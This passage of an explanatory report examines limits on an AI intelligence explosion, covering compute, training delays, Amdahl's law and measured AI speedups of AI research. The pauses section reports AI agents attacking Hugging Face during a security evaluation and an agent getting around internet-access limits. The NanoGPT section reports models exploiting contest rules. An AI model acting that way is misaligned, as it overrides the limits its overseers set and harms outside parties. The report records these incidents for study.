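This helps only if experiments on much smaller models remain useful. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that experiments on models the size of GPT-3 may reveal little once the best models are many generations beyond it. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because a laboratory also uses those algorithms to improve its best models.

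So far, more efficient training hasn't led researchers to use less compute. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. Over roughly the same period, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three each year. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it, and Barnett's data can't show how much they needed.

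A laboratory short of compute could concentrate on improvements that need fewer large experiments, such as better prompts or software that helps a model use tools. Forethought argues that if there are several ways to improve AI, only one has to avoid the shortage for progress to continue. That approach would have to keep producing gains after researchers have found its easy improvements.

Eth and Davidson think a fixed stock of chips could lower their estimate of $r$ from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, a range that spans the threshold. They also suggest that each increase in compute may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries. Without further increases, the difficulty of finding new ideas could rise faster than it has in the past.

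### Spreading digital researchers more thinly

Digital researchers also need compute to think. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of compute and leaves out experiments. In the model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do per unit of inference compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

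Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 more, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Without AI, its output is 100. If the laboratory divides people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, Tadepalli's formula gives the following results.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Output with AI labour worth 900 researchers | Output with AI labour worth 1,800 | Output with unlimited AI labour |
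|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 379 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,818 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,000,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, doubling its efficiency adds just 5% to output because people still have to do the other half, which is the weak-link problem again. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the 900 digital researchers do nine-tenths of the work and the 100 people do the remaining tenth, so every task gets the same amount of labour. Raising the share to 99% then adds nothing to output, because the laboratory could assign digital researchers to the newly automated tasks only by taking them away from other tasks.

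The slower of the two kinds of progress therefore sets the pace. For acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply and the limit in the last column of the table. The first condition is the usual threshold for $r$, applied to the efficiency of running models rather than training them. The limit depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

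Tadepalli estimates the returns in efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the returns in capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs, both exceed 1. Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support a precise figure.

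The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons and requires several strong assumptions. Tadepalli assumes a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to represent the work of an AI laboratory, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. METR designed those tasks to test models, so a laboratory's work could include a much larger share of long projects.

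The efficiency estimate is simpler but even more important to the result. Tadepalli divides yearly efficiency growth by the growth of laboratory staff. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth that differ by more than a factor of ten, and depending on which one is used alone, the returns would be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest estimate comes from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work and counts only gains that don't depend on scale. It is probably too low for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because it leaves out the transformer, which saved a good deal of compute even in small models. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself in his model. Even if both conditions hold, a laboratory could still run short of compute for experiments.

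## Which steps cannot be hurried by faster thinking?

A laboratory with plenty of chips and digital researchers would still have to wait for training runs, which can take months however quickly its planners think, and for factories, which take years to build. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument about such delays in 1967, for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. He argued that when only part of a job is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job can get.

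Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent thinking and 20 waiting for results. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 but the 20 days of waiting remain. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it runs only 4.8 times faster. In general, if a share $p$ of the time runs $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup as

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

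| Share of the time that speeds up | Overall speedup if that share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

After the speedup in the example, waiting takes up 96% of the project. Making thinking another hundred times faster would save less than a day, while halving the wait would cut the project's length almost in half.

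Amdahl's law applies to steps that follow one another, but laboratories can overlap their projects, and researchers usually work on the next model while the current one trains. This produces more models per year, but it doesn't shorten the generation time, which is the time from one model to a successor it helped to make. For example, a model that finishes training in June can't help design one that began training in April.

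### Three loops, three kinds of delay

The three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe differ in how long each round has to wait.

| Loop | Main wait in each round | Typical length | Chance that the loop alone could sustain acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 3 months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Bringing new technology into factories and making a stock of chips | Many months | About 65% |
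| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | About 80% |

The probabilities are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson and colleagues give the slowest loop the best chance of accelerating because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, while software improvements may get harder to find. They expect a laboratory that wants fast progress to start with the improvements that have the shortest delays and move to slower ones as the quick ones run out.

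### Training runs and experiments

The Transformer news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a long run commits a laboratory to the algorithms and chips it had at the start. A competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake it. If better algorithms and chips make each day of training more productive at a continuous rate $g$ per year, the best length for a run that has to finish by a fixed date is $1/g$ years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together they improve about fourfold, which makes $g$ about 1.4 and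 the best length 8.6 months. If the trend toward longer runs continues, they will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

By the same formula, if algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month. Each model would benefit from newer algorithms, but a one-month run performs only about an eighth as many calculations as an 8.6-month run on the same chips.

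More chips can also shorten a training run, but only up to a point. Training is a long series of updates to the model's parameters, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips can process more examples for each update, but they can't start the next update before the current one finishes.

Smaller experiments finish sooner, but their running times add up when each experiment depends on the results of the last. A new method that needs five rounds, each with three days of thought and two days of computing, takes 25 days to develop. Researchers who think 100 times faster would still need just over ten days, nearly all of it computing time.

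### Chips, power and buildings

According to Davidson and colleagues, factories can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but making as many new chips as already exist takes about a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the computing capacity manufacturers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which suggests a somewhat faster pace. A laboratory can therefore move most of its work to a better chip design only gradually.

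Designing the chip takes time too. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that design teams are under immense pressure to cut the time it takes to check a new chip from years to months. Faster thinking could speed up the checking, but chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest part. In late 2025 that was probably the fast memory inside AI chips, so designing processors faster would have done little to increase the supply.

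Epoch AI estimates how long a laboratory has to wait for more compute, depending on what it has to buy or build.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or its power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

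Some builders have been much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money to build, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Typical construction times therefore include a good deal of delay that isn't physically necessary.

Larger sites are harder to build that quickly. At the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The low end is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres put at about 946 megawatts. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI normally allows another 150 days to fit out the interior and install and connect the computers.

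Epoch AI predicted that these waits would soon slow the growth of compute, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning and use. This would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading laboratories' spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

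Chip research also depends on physical experiments, as Davidson and colleagues note. Some physical work goes faster with more equipment. A robot arm needs 116 days to practise a ten-second grasp a million times, but a thousand arms can do it in under three hours. More equipment doesn't help when a test has to show how something changes over time. Finding out whether a chip still works after a year of use takes a year, unless engineers can imitate the wear with heat or higher voltage and trust the result.

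AI systems may also need records of how people do each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought investigated whether this would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and doubted that it would. Many workplaces could collect records at the same time, but recording how a decision turned out a year later still takes a year.

### Work that waits for people

When people have to approve a machine's work, they can become the slowest step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but reviewers couldn't keep up.

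| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

After the announcement, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company kept up mainly by having software do the reviewing.

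Developers didn't reverse a larger share of the changes afterward, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But some faults take longer to appear, and others never lead anyone to reverse a change. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

Human review, unlike a training run, is a step that a laboratory can choose to skip. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains and others who think people must remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans."

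Human review is also declining in open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed code changes per quarter. People typically reviewed a smaller share of the changes that showed traces of AI than of those that didn't, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it. But reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on changes with no trace of AI.

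### Deliberate pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also deliberately paused some of their training. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and had stopped running them with tools, after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

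By 17 November, Epoch AI had published tests of two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The pauses therefore didn't prevent new models for long, though we can't tell from these dates how much the pauses delayed these two.

People choose how long a pause lasts, so faster research shortens it only if it gives them a reason to restart sooner, such as better safeguards. A pause also delays more progress when progress is faster. At ten times the current pace, a two-week pause would delay progress that now takes 20 weeks. Ord mentions the possibility of requiring pauses at set levels of capability. Suppose a laboratory had to stop for a month after every doubling of ability. It would spend a seventh of its time waiting if each doubling took six months of work, and about nine-tenths if each took three days.

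### What a minimum generation time rules out

If a step in the loop always takes at least some fixed time, that also limits the kind of growth that is possible. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord instead divides the process into rounds, each with a gain in ability and a generation time.

If each round of self-improvement takes at least three months, no more than four rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so the total after any number of years is finite, however large the gains are.

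Ability can still grow faster than any exponential. If it starts at 2 units and is squared every three-month round, it reaches 65,536 after one year and about $10^{77}$ after two. Ability doubles once in the first round, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the doubling time shrinks toward zero while the generation time stays at three months. Ord therefore warns that a shrinking doubling time doesn't show that ability will reach infinity in a finite time.

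To reach infinity by a definite date, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their gains have to add up to more than any limit. If $T_n$ is the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is its gain in ability, Ord's theorem says that this happens exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

He calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many steps. If the condition isn't met, larger gains can't make up for it.

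But whether growth reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it is in practice, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, round $n$ takes $1/n$ years and multiplies ability $A$ by $2^A$. The total time, $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite. Yet if ability starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four rounds, which take 25 months. In the other example, round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ of a unit. Ability becomes infinite after about 100 years but gains only about ten units in the first ten years.

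The theorem affects forecasts based on continuous equations, such as the example in which efficiency becomes infinite after 167 days. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, only one complete round would fit into that time.

### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times, the time each round of improvement takes, can shrink to zero. They currently range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model to decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips. He expects that AI could shorten many of them considerably before each reached some minimum. If every round improves ability by the same percentage, progress would go through four phases.

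The following example assumes a gain of 50% per round. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Phase | Length of a round | Growth in ability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 12 months | 1.5-fold |
| Rise toward machine pace | Falling from 12 months to 1 | Rising from 1.5-fold to 130-fold |
| Steady machine pace | 1 month | 130-fold |
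| Levelling off | 1 month | Falling toward none |

Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase, which lasts a little under five years here. If rounds had no minimum length, infinitely many would fit into the five years after they began to shrink. The minimum limits the number to 16, over which ability grows about 660-fold.

Ability could level off well before it reached any limit on intelligence itself. Ord says the causes could include the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and gaps in the training data. He considers this sequence plausible but doesn't estimate how short the rounds could become. In the example, if each round took at least three months instead of one, steady growth would fall from 130-fold a year to fivefold. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

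### Ways to shorten the loop

Eth and Davidson argue that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because a laboratory can use better algorithms to finish its training runs sooner. Suppose a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could finish the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. If each run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75% as long.

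Using efficiency gains to shorten training runs leaves less for improving the models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how much this slows acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double a sixth time to halve the length of training runs, because otherwise training would limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law implies. By this estimate, retraining makes acceleration take about 20% longer.

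A simple simulation in the same research note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI systems have just automated all AI research and calculates how long they take to reach infinite ability in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, after a first run of 30 days | Retraining, after a first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
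| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time, partly because it uses half the laboratory's compute. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes laboratories shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so they are already short when full automation arrives. So far, runs have been getting longer. But software progress in the simulation starts about ten times as fast as today's, and at that pace the formula for the best run length gives about a month, which favours the 30-day column. The simulation doesn't test Ord's argument, because it updates one model continuously and has no minimum generation time.

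A laboratory can also improve a model without a long training run, by giving it better prompts and tools or by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model a little further. An agent that redesigned the software around itself every ten minutes could complete almost 13,000 rounds in three months. Ord expects the gains from such a loop to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Eth and Davidson accept that methods without long training runs might not sustain progress, and they noted in 2025 that fine-tuning was becoming more important for developing new abilities but was also taking longer.

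## How much do AI systems speed up AI research today?

AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic, and OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day. The effect on the speed of research is harder to measure, because laboratories can count lines of code and hours of agent time but have no agreed unit for a discovery. Most of the figures also come from companies measuring themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies.

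### Lines of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). People typed only part of the rest, because other software generated some of it automatically. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

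In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures how much code engineers merge, not how good it is.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic was unlikely to assign someone to them for that long, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

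Epoch AI had language models estimate, from public records, how long each change to the code of OpenAI's agent Codex would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors completed work estimated at more than 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

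### Tasks with a fixed score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

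This is strong evidence that models have improved at this kind of work, since the task stayed the same. But Anthropic warns against treating 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. A laboratory's main training program probably leaves less, since experts have already worked on it for years.

Anthropic has also tried a less narrow problem from AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem had a score but no set method. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% after about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

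If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents worked about ten times as many hours as they did. One agent working alone would have needed 33 days around the clock, so running them in parallel saved a lot of time. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

### How much of the work AI leads

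In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to cover all of its AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large pieces of work under close direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

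Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The share of work led by AI is also not the same as the speedup. If that 26% of the work had once taken 26% of everybody's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, all the work together would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

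OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In May, they had still run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference compute a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

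The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This count is a closer measure of research progress than agent hours, but OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Agents still need a lot of supervision. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, required at least one human intervention. OpenAI uses another model to judge success, and its figures count every member of the research organisation as a "researcher", including some who manage projects or build infrastructure. The company expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest.

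### Timing people, and asking them

METR ran the best-known experiment on AI assistance between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI was making them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

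That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried to update it. Starting in August 2025, it repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

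METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, the kind that would have shown a large gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

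Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they measure what people believe about AI's effect. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers to three differently worded questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked about speed, the same people gave a median of 3 times. METR had expected this gap, because people who can work faster take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might now build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon, even though a plain chart would have worked almost as well.

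The answers may be too high. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, while METR's trial from the same period found that AI slowed developers down, though the two studies involved different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

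When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) estimated from seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code that the tool sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR regards this as a soft upper limit on how much more productive they became.

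### Eighty-two records in a speed contest

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some evidence of what an AI system can add by itself to a problem that experts have already worked on, which surveys and timing studies don't show. Contestants train a small language model on the same eight chips until its error in predicting a fixed sample of text falls to a set value, and the fastest program holds the record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the training time fell from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup over 82 records.

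The contest is small, but its results have spread to large models. The third record introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, which the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup, by the origin of their techniques. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a further factor of 3, and original inventions by a further factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

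In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the gains had taken. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1% saved, on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. Records since January 2025 took about 16 hours per 1% by this method, which METR valued at $150 an hour and rounded to $2,500 per 1%. All 82 records took around 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

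Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. Once an idea worked, finishing it could take as little as ten minutes. The estimates leave out general thinking and discussion, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. They also leave out the outside research that contributors borrowed from. An original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as a borrowed one.

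Each 1% cut in training time took about as much work when training took a minute and a half as when it took three minutes. In Jones's model of research, that would put $\beta$, the exponent for how quickly ideas become scarce, close to zero. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The language model's guesses of the hours worked also agreed only weakly with what the contributors remembered, so the data are too uncertain to support a firm estimate.

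METR then had six AI models try to improve on record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model had one run of up to $10,000 over five days, with 32 chips for experiments. To compare them with people, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which the agent would achieve a larger gain than a human with the same money, and above which the human would achieve more.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because the models had kept versions that ran fastest only by chance. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the two newest did best.

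| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that survived re-testing | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the gain that the contest's maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |
| Expenditure horizon if a human 1% costs $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| If a human 1% costs $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| If a human 1% costs $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's central estimate is that $10,000 spent on people would have produced a gain of about 4%. The agents found the equivalent of one or two ordinary human contributions.

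The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, while METR's human price leaves out compute. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute for all their records. If Opus 4.8 used its full budget and spent 70–90% of it on experiments, its own thinking cost between $1,000 and $3,000, while a person's time for the same 1.5% would have cost $3,750. So the agent may have worked more cheaply than a person but wasted money on experiments. A cheaper agent would still have run out of ideas, though, and METR found that lowering the agent's costs would not have changed the horizon or the largest gain very much.

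The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading training data, the "coolest one". He described most of the others as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mostly combinations of a few settings. He would have rejected some of the changes because they exploited the rules, for instance by stopping training as soon as the error reached the target.

Four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. One agent noticed that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a fault that people had missed for months. METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate in depth, but a random sample of recent human records would be about as deep.

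The contrast with Anthropic's 52-fold speedup is largely due to the different starting points. In the contest's first months, when contributors were mostly adding known techniques, a 1% gain cost about $200 in human work, less than a tenth of what it cost later. An agent that knows those techniques can apply them very quickly to an unimproved program, but few are left to apply after 78 records.

Newer models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study did not include Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on a test of exploring unfamiliar games, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The study also measured agents working alone, while laboratories mostly use them alongside people.

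Most research has no exact score like the contest's. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

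### What eight times the code is worth

In April 2026, two months before it reported the eightfold rise in code, Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos Preview that the speedup from AI fell "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic has not published how it reached this conclusion. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, worked out how the eightfold rise in code and the much smaller speedup in overall progress could both be true (Kwa 2026).

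His simplest model assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, and that AI helps only with coding. If coding took a share $\beta$ of their time before AI, and they now produce $M$ times as much code, then each researcher's output rises by a factor of

$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ used for scarce ideas. If $M$ is 8 and half the time is spent on coding, $U$ is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

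The answer barely changes if coding and other work replace each other more or less easily than this formula assumes. Output per researcher would be 2.75 times as high with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 2.91 times as high with an elasticity of 2. With the lower elasticity, researchers would shift their time toward the work that AI can't do, and coding would fall from 50% to 17% of their hours. They would then have to write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. With the higher elasticity, they would spend 83% of their hours coding and would need to be only 4.8 times as fast. Anthropic could narrow this down by reporting how its researchers now spend their time.

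These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the middle estimate, a factor of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they barely need. Kwa mentions a colleague's tool for drawing all the dependencies between a project's tasks. His best guess is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

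More productive researchers still have to share the laboratory's chips. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, in which the pace of research equals labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. The exponents are uncertain, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* favours a share of about two-thirds for compute. With compute held fixed, the estimates of output per researcher imply the following:

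| Output per researcher | Basis | Overall pace if labour's share is 55% | If labour's share is one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | High end of METR's survey | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.5 times | Kwa's best guess | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | Poll of Anthropic's research staff | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | If research had risen as much as code | 3.1 times | 2 times |

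Only the last two rows show a doubling. A fourfold gain per researcher is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April statement unless labour's share is below 55%. Kwa's guess is consistent with the statement at either share. Cunningham and colleagues use similar reports from engineers to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that compute limits research there. On 7 August the company restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. In the NanoGPT contest, by contrast, where a full training run takes under two minutes, one leading contributor said the bottleneck was "ideas,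 not compute".

People can also hold research back in ways that a count of merged lines of code would not show. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) judges that OpenAI's models have not improved on real research tasks. OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on tasks set by its researchers generally rose between January and July. Both could be true, because success rates can rise as researchers learn which tasks to give agents, even if the agents' abilities don't change.

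AI capabilities have improved faster lately, judging by METR's time horizons, but spending on compute has also grown. Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of the improvement came from AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, which would be better evidence than the share of code that AI systems write.

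### More hands, or better judgement

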